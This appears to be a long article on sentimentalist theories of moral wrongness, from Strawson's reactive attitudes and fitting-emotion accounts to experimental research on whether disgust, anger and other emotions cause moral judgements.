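Other facts change how she sees the runner himself. He may be four years old, or so deluded that he believes the passengers are hunting him. Philosophers now usually call such facts exemptions. They suggest that it makes no sense, at least for the moment, to demand the same regard from him as from other people, but they do not show that he took care to avoid her. Strawson also included, as a less important group, pleas such as "He wasn't himself", which apply to people under great strain or hypnotic suggestion.

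People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards someone with an exemption. They think about how to treat, train, manage or avoid him. They may fear, pity, fight or even love him, but they do not resent him or feel grateful to him, and they cannot quarrel with him. The line is not sharp, since parents gradually treat a growing child less as someone to train and more as someone to reason with. Most people can also see a normal adult this way for a while, perhaps to get relief from a difficult colleague, but Strawson thought that nobody could keep it up with everyone.

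A fairly good test is that resentment fits when someone from whom people can sensibly demand regard has shown ill will or disregard. The warden showed the driver neither, so the driver's resentment does not fit. The cleaner was treated with disregard, so resentment would have fitted even though she felt none.

But the test misclassifies some acts. A job candidate may want her rival to fail and do nothing worse than prepare better than he does. A father may open his grown daughter's letters only out of affection, and still wrong her. One could answer that the rival has no claim to the candidate's good wishes, while the daughter has a claim to her privacy. That is probably correct, but it uses the idea of a moral claim to decide what counts as sufficient regard. Strawson wrote of a "reasonable" degree of goodwill, and he could leave "reasonable" unexplained because he was not trying to define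 wrongness. A philosopher who wants to build a definition on his account has to explain it.

### Whether the practice needs a justification from outside

Strawson was writing about free will. Determinism is roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything that happens, including everything people do. Those he called pessimists thought that if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame. Those he called optimists answered that blame and punishment are still justified because they influence behaviour for the better. Strawson agreed with the pessimists that this answer leaves something out, since people who condemn a cruel act are doing more than trying to influence the person who did it. But he thought the missing part was the reactive attitudes themselves, not some special freedom from causes.

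Strawson considered how determinism could make attitudes such as gratitude and resentment inappropriate. It would not excuse every injury, as universal goodwill would, because people whose acts have causes can still act out of malice. It also could not exempt everyone as abnormal, because abnormality cannot be the normal condition. The remaining possibility was that people who believed in determinism might take the objective attitude to everyone, all the time. Strawson thought this practically inconceivable for human beings. He added that if they did have the choice, it would be rational to decide by asking whether human life would be richer or poorer for it, and the truth of determinism would not settle that.

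Westermarck had already observed that determinists and their opponents feel the same moral emotions. He thought that people who see a conflict between determinism and these emotions confuse being caused to act with being compelled to act.

Strawson concluded that people can criticise and justify particular reactions within the practice, but that the practice as a whole "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". He compared it to forming beliefs about the future from past experience. People can show that a particular forecast was careless, but they did not choose the general habit and could not give it up.

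Commentators disagree about how this argument works. Pamela Hieronymi, in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes two common interpretations. On the first, Strawson claims that people are psychologically incapable of abandoning the reactive attitudes altogether. On the second, he makes the conceptual point that nobody can support or challenge a whole practice using ideas which that practice creates. She thinks neither prepares a reader for what his text contains. The psychological claim would be a weak basis for a justification, since people cannot stop seeing the two lines of a familiar optical illusion as unequal and are still wrong about them. McGeer (2014) finds a third strand in the lecture and describes Strawson's position as openly consequentialist, meaning that it rests partly on the good these practices do. Strawson's remark about gains and losses to human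 life gives this reading some support.

Strawson returned to the subject in *Skepticism and Naturalism* (1985), where he maintained that the attitudes as a whole were safe from sceptical argument. McKenna and Russell quote the passage at the start of their introduction to *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*. According to De Mesel's *P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, some years later Strawson accepted a criticism by Rajendra Prasad and gave up one of the arguments in "Freedom and Resentment" that determinism is irrelevant to moral responsibility. He eventually said plainly that a responsible person must have been able to do otherwise.

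The fitting-resentment theory needs only the claim that particular reactions can be fitting or unfitting. That is easy to accept for the driver and the warden, but harder for a town where nobody minds when servants are cheated. A critic of the town has to appeal to something in its own practice, such as the anger its householders feel when a merchant cheats them.

### Gibbard on guilt and anger

Strawson described when people feel and withhold these attitudes. Gibbard, in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), used them to analyse moral judgement. According to Moral Apologetics' *Summary of John Hare's God's Call (Part 8)*, someone who judges her own act morally reprehensible expresses her acceptance of norms that impartially prescribe guilt for her and resentment or anger for others. On this view, an act is wrong when it warrants guilt in the person who did it and anger in other people.

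Gibbard meant this as an account of morality in a narrow sense. Stephen Darwall (2022), in *A Gibbardian Account of (Narrow) Moral Concepts*, explains that morality in this sense concerns the requirements people hold themselves and one another to through guilt and blame. In a wider sense, morality covers the whole question of how to live. A talented pianist who gives up music for television may be making a mistake about how to live, but most people would not think she should feel guilty or that her neighbours should be angry.

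The idea of accepting a norm gives Gibbard an advantage over Westermarck, whose theory had trouble with the man who agrees that it is wrong to help a friend avoid his debts but has no tendency to disapprove of it. Gibbard can say that this man accepts a norm calling for anger at people who give such help, but does not yet feel that anger. Gibbard can also explain the bored clerk, who can accept a norm against false receipts without being in any particular mood.

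Gibbard thought that to call anger warranted is to express acceptance of norms that support it, not to report a further fact that people discover. He therefore keeps the emotivists' view that moral judgements express states of mind, though the state is no longer a raw feeling, and he inherits their problem about "if" clauses. Simon Blackburn has questioned whether accepting norms has to be a special state. In an essay for the same 2022 collection as Darwall's, he argues that people's doubts about their own emotions come from a self-consciousness that their social nature can explain. The driver who wonders whether he should be so angry with the warden may just be noticing how he looks to the people in the street. Blackburn's account would bring Gibbard's theory closer to Hume's.

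Howard Nye (2022), in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, uses a similar analysis to explain why people have reason to do what morality requires. He proposes that an act is morally required when it is fitting to feel obliged to do it. Feeling obliged to do something includes being motivated to do it, and Nye thinks that having a reason to do something just means that it is fitting to be motivated to do it. If both proposals are correct, people have reason to do whatever morality requires, by the meaning of the words. But the second proposal is at least as open to dispute as the conclusion. Someone who doubts that he has any reason to pay his cleaner fairly will also doubt that it is fitting for him to be motivated to do so.

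### D'Arms and Jacobson

D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson have worked on fitting emotions since the 1990s. In *Rational Sentimentalism* (2023) they argue that shameful traits are those it is fitting to be ashamed of, not simply those that make people ashamed. They give the same kind of account of the funny, the disgusting and the fearsome.

D'Arms and Jacobson insist that an emotion can fit its object and still be morally objectionable. Their example, which Olson (2023) cites in his review of *Rational Sentimentalism*, is a racist joke that is funny. There are moral reasons not to be amused by it, but these do not show that it isn't funny. Concluding that an emotion does not fit because it is wrong to feel it commits what they call the moralistic fallacy. It is also a mistake to conclude that an emotion fits because it is admirable to feel it. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of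 his own has done nothing for which guilt is fitting, though people rightly admire him for feeling it.

They think that the wrong cannot be defined in the way they define the shameful, because guilt can fit an act that isn't wrong. Their example is Agamemnon, who in Greek myth sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia so that his fleet could succeed at Troy. Even if this was what he morally ought to do, guilt would still fit, because he betrayed his own child. They conclude that guilt can fit either a wrong or a personal betrayal.

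Olson replies that every personal betrayal is wrong in one respect, even when it is right overall. If guilt can also be fitting in one respect but not overall, guilt and wrongness match again. Agamemnon's act was wrong and worthy of guilt when considered as killing his daughter, but neither when considered as killing her to save the expedition. This implies that guilt would not be fitting once he had taken everything into account, which D'Arms and Jacobson deny.

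Gibbard's analysis suggests another reply, because it requires anger in other people as well as guilt in the agent. If Agamemnon did what he ought to have done, it is doubtful that strangers should be angry with him, even if his guilt is fitting. The analysis then survives the example, but almost entirely because of the requirement of anger.

### The charge of circularity

Later writers often use "resentment" for anger at having been wronged. If that is what the emotion is, the definition of wrongness seems to lead nowhere:

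1. An act is wrong when resentment of it is fitting.
2. Resentment is fitting when it represents the act correctly.
3. Resentment represents the act as wrong.
4. So an act is wrong when it is correct to represent it as wrong.

A rationalist can accept the conclusion, and no one could learn what wrongness is from it. Nye expects the strongest initial opposition to his own theory to come from philosophers who believe that emotions such as guilt already involve moral judgements.

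Westermarck knew of a similar objection. Many moralists held that a person who hears of a murder can be indignant only after realising that it is wrong. He replied that nobody could have made such judgements unless somebody had first felt moral emotions. This reply alone just restates his theory, but it gets some support from his definition of resentment, which requires only that someone see a living being as the cause of pain. Animals can do that without any idea of wrongness.

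People often stay angry without thinking that anyone has done wrong. D'Arms and Jacobson make the same point about fear, using the example of people who know that flying is safer than driving but are still frightened on every flight. Likewise, a woman may be convinced that her brother was right to sell their late mother's house and still be furious with him for selling it. If her anger included the judgement that he had wronged her, she would have to believe both that he had and that he had not. It is simpler to say that her anger does not include that judgement.

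Westermarck's reply is enough for the claim about origins, but it is less helpful for defining wrong acts as those that resentment fits. If resentment represents its object only as a living cause of pain, it correctly represents a dentist who drills a tooth, so the definition would make the drilling wrong. Requiring the resentment to be impartial doesn't help, since an impartial onlooker can also see that the drilling hurts. Westermarck did not have this problem, because he never said that wrongness depends on whether resentment fits.

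In Strawson's account, ill will falls between pain and wrongness. It is more than a cause of pain, but someone can notice it without having the concept of wrong. Hieronymi quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that even a dog can tell being stumbled over from being kicked. She suspects that the dog may only be registering whether to fight or flee, while people care about how the other person regards them. Neither reaction depends on a moral judgement. But the examples of the job candidate and the father with the letters show that ill will is not the same as wrongness.

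D'Arms and Jacobson identify anger by what it moves people to do. They think that certain basic human emotions each have a goal and an urgent tendency to pursue it. The goal of fear is to avoid a threat, and the goal of anger is to retaliate. This lets them describe anger without mentioning wrongness. Olson objects that it sounds perverse to say that parents angry with their children typically want to retaliate. D'Arms and Jacobson can answer that decent people are often unaware of such motives, but Olson then asks whether attributing motives to people that they would deny is any more charitable than attributing contradictory beliefs to them. They would still have to explain when it is fitting to be in a state that aims at retaliation, since the aim alone does not settle this.

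Wiggins and McDowell accept the circle but deny that it is harmful. McDowell argued in the 1980s that a dangerous thing merits fear and does not merely cause it, and that values generally are related to human responses in this way. On this view, neither the value nor the response comes first. For example, it is hard to explain what amusement is without saying that it is a response to what is funny, or what "funny" means without mentioning amusement. People nevertheless learn both ideas together. A child laughs at some things, sees what others laugh at, and discovers that some jokes are better than they first seemed. Wiggins thought that the sense of humour and the range of things people find funny develop by adjusting to each other.

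The same could be true of resentment and wrongness. A child gets angry when his sister takes a toy, and an adult tells him that it was her turn. He learns that his anger was out of place, and also what taking turns is. Explaining "wrong" through resentment and resentment through "wrong" doesn't define either word for someone who understands neither, but it may still describe how the two are connected. This is a good defence of the conceptual claim, which says only that nobody can explain moral words without referring to emotions.

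This view also abandons Westermarck's aim of explaining moral concepts through emotions that existed before them, since it holds that the moral emotion does not exist in its full form until the concept does. A rationalist could also agree that resentment and wrongness belong together, but ask why the emotion deserves more credit than the reasoning that corrected it.

### The demon and the saint

The other objection doesn't depend on what resentment contains. Suppose a woman has spent her life nursing the sick without pay, has wronged nobody and wishes everybody well. A demon tells her neighbour that it will torture a thousand people unless he resents her for nursing the sick by midnight. The neighbour has an excellent reason to resent her, and if a pill would make him do so, he probably ought to take it. So if an act is wrong whenever there is good enough reason to resent it, the woman has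 done wrong by nursing the sick, which is absurd.

Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen discussed demons of this sort in *The Strike of the Demon* (2004). Philosophers call the demon's threat the wrong kind of reason for the emotion, because the demon's victims, though they matter a great deal, have nothing to do with how the nurse has treated anyone. In a milder, everyday case, an employee may have good reason not to resent a manager who bullies him, because the resentment will keep him awake and spoil his work, but this does not make the bullying acceptable.

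One response is that the neighbour has a reason to want to resent the nurse, or to make himself resent her, but no reason to resent her. Gibbard drew this kind of distinction between feeling an emotion and wanting to feel it. The distinction is plausible here because the threat cannot produce the resentment directly. The neighbour can think about the thousand victims and still find nothing to hold against the nurse, just as someone offered money to believe that it is raining cannot believe it by thinking of the money.

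However, the facts that can directly change an emotion are only a rough guide to whether it fits. A man who is angry with his sister for breaking a promise may calm down at once when he remembers that her husband died last week. The death may not excuse the broken promise, since she made and broke it a month earlier. He calms down because he sees that it would be unkind to be angry with her now.

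D'Arms and Jacobson's distinction between fit and morality deals with both cases more directly. The demon's threat and the sister's grief bear on whether it would be good to feel the emotion, but whether the emotion fits depends only on what the nurse or the sister did, and why. The nurse showed nobody ill will, so resentment of her does not fit, even under the demon's threat.

But anyone who defines wrongness as what resentment fits still has to say which facts about an act make resentment fitting. If the answer is "those that make it wrong", the definition is circular again. If it is "those that show ill will", the nurse did nothing wrong, but the same may then be true of the father who opened the letters. Wiggins and McDowell can accept the circular answer, but a philosopher who hoped to explain wrongness entirely in other terms cannot.

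Another question is what makes any emotion fitting. D'Arms and Jacobson defend the claim that anger can be fitting by pointing to a human concern with what people do and why. They call this concern deep, because people could not get rid of it without great sacrifice, if at all, and wide, because it shows up in many commitments and tendencies besides anger. Olson points out that fear and hatred of outsiders might also be deep and wide, and nobody should conclude that they are fitting. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that critical reflection can undermine some human tendencies, but Olson asks why it could not undermine anger too, and says that the nature of fit remains obscure. *The alchemists* (2025), an article about D'Arms and Jacobson's book, raises a related doubt about whether they can ground values in facts about human sentiments and also treat those values as fundamental.

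Westermarck would have taken this obscurity as a sign that there was nothing to explain. On his view, the neighbour could resent the nurse by mistake if he believed a lie about her, but once he knew the facts there was no further question of whether his emotion was correct. The pill makes that hard to accept. Suppose it gives the neighbour a lasting and apparently impartial tendency to disapprove of people who nurse the sick, without giving him any false belief about them. In Westermarck's second sense, he can now truly say that the nurse acts wrongly. A philosopher who believes in fitting emotions can say that the neighbour is mistaken about her, even though the pill saved a thousand people.

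## Experimental evidence that emotions cause moral judgements

Several kinds of experiment bear on whether emotions cause moral judgements. Psychologists have made people feel sick or angry for reasons unrelated to the acts they were judging. They have also tested people with blunted emotions and questioned people who could not explain their own judgements.

### What the causal claim predicts

If anger makes the passenger on the platform think that the runner did wrong, an angrier passenger who saw the same thing should judge him more harshly, and one who could not get angry should judge him less harshly or not at all. Anger and condemnation usually occur together, but this proves little because the anger could just as well follow the judgement. Emotion Researcher's *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment* describes researchers who deny that emotion affects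 moral judgement at all. They think emotion may move people to act on a judgement without helping to produce it.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt defended a strong form of the causal claim in 2001. According to his social intuitionist model, someone who hears about incest feels a flash of revulsion, knows at once that it is wrong, and only then looks for reasons. Haidt counted moral emotions among the intuitions that cause judgements, but did not think every intuition was an emotion. Evidence that people judge quickly and without reasoning therefore supports his model more than it supports the causal claim.

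The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007) that believing theft is wrong consists in having a lasting disposition to feel emotions such as anger at thieves and guilt about one's own thefts. Shaun Nichols gave emotion a smaller role in *Sentimental Rules* (2004). He argued that people learn a set of rules, and that emotional responses make some of these rules seem more serious than others. On his account, a feeling should not make an act seem wrong unless there is a rule for it to support.

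Joshua May gives a rationalist interpretation of the same experiments. In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), he argued that feelings unrelated to an act barely change how people judge it, and that people with emotional deficits make mostly normal moral judgements. He accepts that emotions can help people reason, for instance by drawing their attention to something that matters.

### Disgust with an unrelated cause

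Westermarck's theory is about resentment, but most of the experiments used disgust. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) explains why. People usually get angry because they think somebody has behaved badly, so making them angry in an experiment may also give them a moral judgement. A rotten smell can disgust people who don't think anyone has done wrong. If the smell also makes them condemn a theft more strongly, the disgust itself is probably responsible.

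Thalia Wheatley and Haidt published the first experiment of this kind in 2005. They hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often", and then gave them short stories about wrongdoing. People judged the same acts more harshly when the story contained their word. In one story a student council representative only chose topics for discussion, but some readers still thought he was up to something. The average rating of his behaviour, however, stayed near the "not wrong" end of the scale.

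In 2008, Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues reported similar results with a spray that smelled of flatulence. They also tried a filthy desk, the memory of a disgusting experience, and a film scene in which a drug addict searches a revolting toilet. These three affected only people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations.

One of the largest effects came from a 2011 study in which Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people water, fruit punch or Swedish Bitters, a herbal digestive aid. The participants then rated six acts, including shoplifting, taking bribes and eating one's own dead dog. Those who drank the bitters judged the acts much more harshly. The effect size *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, was 1.09 for bitters against water and 1.22 for bitters against punch. Psychologists usually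 call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

Landy and Goodwin collected every experiment they could find, published or not, on whether disgust affects moral judgement. Across 50 studies and about 5,000 participants, disgust made judgements of wrongdoing slightly harsher (*d* = 0.11, 95% CI 0.04 to 0.19). This effect accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in people's judgements. The average effect was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that experiments that failed to find the effect often went unpublished.

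They corrected for this by estimating how many small studies with weak or negative results were missing and adding them to the calculation. Adding ten such studies lowered the average effect to −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10. Such corrections depend on assumptions about why small studies report larger effects. The unpublished studies also suggest a smaller effect, without relying on those assumptions.

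Landy and Goodwin treated even the effect size of 0.11 as an upper limit, because the experiments may have provoked other emotions besides disgust. Someone filling in a questionnaire at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the researcher for not cleaning it. In that case, part of the small effect would have come from something closer to resentment.

Tastes and smells seemed to affect moral judgements more than pictures or memories did, so the experiment with the bitter drink was a good one to repeat. *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, by Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, combined 11 repetitions from American and European universities, with 1,137 participants in total. The bitter drink did disgust people, who rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, compared with 1.4 for water. But their average rating of moral wrongness, on a 100-point scale, was 70.7 after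 the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after punch.

One of their statistical models did show a reliable difference between bitters and water. Disgust is a poor explanation for this difference, because people who drank punch judged at least as harshly as those who drank bitters. The original experiment had also found an especially large effect among political conservatives, but only 19 took part. Among the 142 conservatives in the main analysis of the repetitions, those who drank punch tended to judge more harshly than those who drank bitters.

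A more recent review, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), reaches a different conclusion. It reports an average effect of 0.40 across 101 studies, on a scale almost identical to *d*. The average was 0.30 for studies of disgust felt at the time rather than general sensitivity to disgust.

However, they used only peer-reviewed publications, and so left out unpublished studies, in which Landy and Goodwin had found almost no effect. Nearly half of their studies were correlational. They included measures of political orientation, religiosity and attitudes to other groups as well as judgements of particular acts, but omitted the 11 repetitions of the bitter-drink experiment. They mostly found no publication bias, but their checks for it are unreliable when studies differ as much as these do. Landy and Goodwin's estimate is more trustworthy on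 the narrower question of whether disgust from an unrelated source makes people judge acts more harshly.

People who are easily disgusted tend to judge moral wrongs more severely. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 in data from more than 72,000 people. But Landy and Jared Piazza, in *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, found that sensitivity to many other feelings also predicts people's moral evaluations, and that sensitivity to disgust also predicts evaluations unrelated to morality. These correlations may arise simply because some people react strongly to everything.

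### Stray feelings and feelings about the act

These results count against the idea that people decide how wrong an act is by noticing how bad they feel. If they did, a foul taste should have made shoplifting seem worse. The results are weaker evidence against Westermarck's view that disapproval is hostility towards a particular person, because feeling sick after a herbal drink does not make someone more hostile towards the shoplifter. Similarly, tickling people while they read a joke might not make them think it any funnier, but their amusement at the joke could still be why they call it funny.

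One of Salvo and colleagues' comparisons fits this reply. Disgust with no particular target had no effect on judgements of other people, averaging −0.03 over eight studies, whereas disgust directed at another person had an average effect of 0.68 over 12 studies. The difference became much less certain when Salvo and colleagues removed extreme results, but it is what we would expect if a feeling has to be about somebody before it changes what people think of that person.

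Several sentimentalists had cited the disgust experiments as evidence for their view, so they can hardly use this reply to call the test irrelevant now that it has failed. After finding no effect when participants plunged an arm into something slimy, Schnall's team also suggested that people discount a feeling when its source is obvious. But the source of a bitter taste is obvious too, as Landy and Goodwin point out, and Eskine's bitter-taste experiment had originally produced a huge effect.

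Experiments that provoke anger unrelated to the acts being judged test Westermarck's theory more closely. In 2013 Angelika Seidel and Prinz played people an irritating noise and found that they condemned harmful and unfair acts more strongly, but not impure ones. The sound of vomiting made people condemn impure acts more strongly, but not harmful or unfair ones. In 1999 Julie Goldberg, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock showed people a film of a violent crime and then asked them about unrelated cases of harm. The film made people harsher only if they believed that the criminal had gone unpunished, although those who knew he had been punished were just as angry.

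An emotion that aims at retaliation might behave this way, since punishment would satisfy it. But later work on anger has been less encouraging. In six experiments with 727 participants, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues (2018) examined how happiness, sadness and anger unrelated to a moral dilemma affected people's responses to it, and found no significant effect of anger.

Physical discomfort may affect moral judgements more than disgust does. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016) had 77 students keep a gloved hand in imitation vomit, ice water or lukewarm water while they rated various acts from 0 to 7. For moderate offences, such as lying to a good friend, the average rating was 4.1 in ice water, 3.6 in the vomit and 3.4 in lukewarm water. Only the difference between ice water and lukewarm water was statistically reliable.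 The result needs repeating because each group had only about 25 students. Annoyance with the researchers may also have influenced some ratings in the ice water group.

It is much harder to change the emotion that an act itself arouses. Making the act crueller gives people more to be angry about, but also a better reason to condemn it. Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, addressed this problem with matched descriptions. For example, somebody deliberately drops a cockroach on another person's plate in one description, and a cockroach runs across the plate in the other. They scanned the brains of 22 people who read such descriptions and subtracted the response to the cockroach alone. The remaining activity looked more like a response to anger than to disgust.

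Identifying an emotion from brain activity is risky, especially in so few people. The finding is still useful to Westermarck, because it suggests that even revolting misconduct mainly makes people angry. But it does not show that the anger produces the judgement, since a rationalist would also expect readers to be angry once they know that someone dropped the cockroach on purpose.

Matthew Feinberg and colleagues (2012) tried to weaken people's emotions without changing the acts they judged. They asked some participants to watch an upsetting film in a way meant to dampen their feelings. Those participants later reacted less strongly to stories about disgusting acts and were less likely to give the usual condemning answer. This result is what we would expect if emotions cause moral judgements. But the instructions also encouraged a different way of thinking, which may have led participants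 to notice different facts about the acts. Those thoughts could have changed the emotion and the judgement separately.

Disgust also seems to affect judgements of people more than judgements of what they do. In *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, Laurent and Li (2024) told 275 people about John, who shoplifted in one version of the story. Some read that he had ordinary habits, and others that he snacked on dead skin from his feet. Those who read about the disgusting habit judged John a more immoral person (*d* = 0.51), but did not judge his offence significantly worse or more deserving of punishment. In a second experiment, with 238 students, the effect on judgements of character was 0.35, again with no reliable effect on judgements of the act. Any theory that explains the wrongness of acts through feelings about people has to account for this difference.

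### Psychopathy and the rules that nobody can suspend

Psychologists have also studied psychopaths, who typically show little guilt or concern for others. If such emotions produce moral judgements, psychopaths' moral judgements should be abnormal.

The usual test comes from Elliot Turiel's research on children. Even young children say that talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. Turiel called rules like the one against talking conventional and rules like the one against hitting moral.

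In 1995 James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals about violations of moral and conventional rules. Unlike the other patients, the psychopaths did not distinguish between the two kinds of rule. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong. Nichols and Prinz both took this as support for the view that moral judgement has an emotional basis.

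But Blair had predicted that the psychopaths would treat hitting like talking in class, as something a teacher could permit. Instead they said that both would be wrong whatever the teacher allowed. Blair suggested that they wanted to show the staff how much they had reformed. If so, their answers are poor evidence of what they thought.

To stop prisoners from calling every act wrong to look good, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) told 109 prisoners how many of the acts on a list were morally wrong and asked them to pick out which ones. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, although some components of psychopathy predicted performance, as did intelligence. In 2018 Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld pooled the research on psychopathy and moral judgement and found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.2.

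Westermarck could say that the test measures the wrong thing. Psychopaths often resent injuries to themselves. On his theory, they should lack resentment on behalf of strangers, but a person can sort acts into the right categories without feeling any. Like the clerk with the false receipt, they may have learned which acts other people call wrong. That reply protects the origin claim but gives up much of the causal claim, because it accepts that people can correctly identify wrong acts without the emotion. May adds that psychopaths also have trouble with attention and learning from their mistakes. Even if their moral judgement were clearly defective, it would therefore be hard to tell whether the defect came from feeling or reasoning.

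In a 2002 study of people with ordinary emotions, Nichols used the distinction between moral and conventional rules. He described a dinner guest who spits into his glass of water before drinking it. Participants tended to say this would be wrong even if the host had said it was all right, though it breaks only a rule of etiquette. Those less prone to disgust were more willing to let the host decide. Nichols concluded that strong feelings can make a rule of etiquette seem more like a moral one.

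In 2009, Edward Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron examined a similar case, in which a guest spits into a napkin. Landy and Goodwin report that people's judgements depended less on how disgusting they found the spitting than on whether they thought it had negatively affected someone. Perhaps Nichols's participants also thought that spitting at the table was unpleasant for the other guests, which would have given them a reason to condemn it even if the host allowed it.

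### Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is low down at the front of the brain. People with damage to it on both sides often keep their intelligence and can still say what the rules are, but feel much less guilt and sympathy. Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues (2007) gave 50 scenarios to six such patients, 12 patients with damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people.

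The groups gave similar answers on most of the scenarios, but the six patients were more willing than the others to approve of doing something terrible to one person to save several. In the best-known example, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the only way to silence the baby is to smother it. A plausible explanation is that most people are horrified by the thought of smothering a baby, and that the patients, who feel less horror, give more weight to the number of lives saved.

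This is fairly good evidence that emotions influence some moral judgements, but it concerns horror at something one might have to do, not resentment of someone who has done it. The patients also still seem to get angry. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel (2007) had a group of them play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The patients refused unfair offers more often than other people did, so they gave up money to deprive someone who had treated them badly.

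A study of attempted harm is more relevant to resentment. Young and colleagues (2010) asked nine patients with this kind of damage to judge people who tried to injure someone and failed, for instance by serving what they wrongly thought was poison. The patients judged these attempts more leniently than the comparison groups did. They could report the intention but gave it less weight. Since resentment responds to ill will, Strawson or Westermarck might expect this of someone who no longer reacts to ill will on other people's behalf.

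May can answer that this part of the brain helps people combine different kinds of information when they make decisions, so damage to it may impair reasoning as well as feeling. The samples are tiny, and the patients' ordinary moral judgements remain mostly intact.

### Judgements that people cannot justify

In an unpublished study from 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to sleep together while travelling. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, and decide not to do it again. Most students said this was wrong. When students objected that a child might be deformed, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception, and he answered their other reasons in a similar way. Many ran out of reasons without changing their minds, which Haidt called moral dumbfounding.

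Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022), in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, call it probably the best-known demonstration in the field, but they doubt the usual interpretation. Haidt's team wrote the story to be harmless, but readers may not have believed it was. People can also perceive harm intuitively, so a quick judgement with no ready explanation could still be about harm.

Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Leeman (2015) asked people whether they accepted the story's assurances. Many did not believe that the siblings' relationship would be unharmed. Once the researchers took such doubts into account, they found hardly anyone who condemned the act for no reason. People may also have condemned the act for its risk, just as someone can think that a drunk driver should not have driven even though he got home safely.

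Cillian McHugh and colleagues have defended the existence of moral dumbfounding. In experiments published in 2017, they found that some participants admitted to having no reason for their judgement but kept it. In 2020 they reported that people who appealed to harm in the case of Julie and Mark often failed to apply the same principle elsewhere. So some people are probably dumbfounded, though how many depends on what researchers count as having a reason.

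Even clear cases of dumbfounding would not establish that emotions cause moral judgements. They would show that people's judgements did not rest on the reasons they gave, but the judgements could have rested on a learned rule that people could not state. Similarly, most English speakers know that "the red big bus" sounds wrong but cannot say why, and no strong emotion is involved.

### Learning that other people condemn an act

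Westermarck thought that resentment could spread from one person to another, and the Japanese psychologists Konishi, Oe and colleagues (2017) found some support for this in *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*. They began by having 237 students read about violations such as downloading films illegally or wearing everyday clothes to a wedding. None had an obvious victim, so any outrage was unlikely to come from sympathy for one. Acts that the students expected more Japanese people to condemn also outraged them more, with a correlation of 0.78 across the 30 scenarios. Individual students also tended to be more outraged by an act when they gave a higher estimate of how many people would condemn it than their classmates did.

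Only the second study tested cause and effect. The researchers told 102 students that most earlier participants had thought an act "extremely bad", or that most had thought it "not terribly bad". The students reported more outrage in the first case and were more willing to fine the offender. Their disgust did not change reliably. The effect on outrage was small. The information explained about 2% of the variation, compared with about 33% for the choice of scenario. In the third study, 687 Japanese adults recalled misconduct they had recently witnessed. Their outrage again rose with the share of people they thought would condemn it, though the correlation was only 0.27.

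Resentment of acts that hurt nobody in particular is close to what Westermarck meant by disinterested resentment, and outrage responded to other people's opinions while disgust did not. But the second study changed what students believed about other people's judgements and then measured an emotion. It did not test whether the emotion made them think the act more wrong. A rationalist can say that a student who hears that most people think an act is extremely bad has some evidence that it is bad, so the student judges it more harshly and then gets angrier.

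### Incest

In 1891, Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop a sexual aversion to each other, and that this aversion leads them to condemn incest in general. If so, people who lived with a brother or sister for longer should be more opposed to incest between people they don't know.

In 2003, Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides asked fewer than 200 American students to rank a list of offences by how wrong they were, including consensual sex between an adult brother and sister. Students who had spent more of their childhood living with a sibling of the opposite sex tended to rank sibling incest as worse. The correlation was modest, but it remained after the researchers accounted for whether the siblings were biologically related. Daniel Fessler and David Navarrete reported similar results in 2004.

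Men who lived with a sister for longer tend to condemn incest between other siblings more strongly. This is harder for a rationalist to explain than most of the other evidence. The years a man spent living with his sister give him no reason to think that incest between two other people is wrong, and he is unlikely to mention those years if asked to justify his view. But families that stay together longer may also be more traditional and might teach their children a stricter view of sex, which could explain the pattern.

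A larger 2007 study by Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides makes that explanation less likely. People who had seen their mother caring for a younger sibling as a newborn were strongly opposed to incest, regardless of how long they had lived with that sibling. Among people who had not seen this, the strength of opposition depended on how long they had lived together. A mechanism that detects close relatives might produce this pattern, which a difference in family values would not easily explain.

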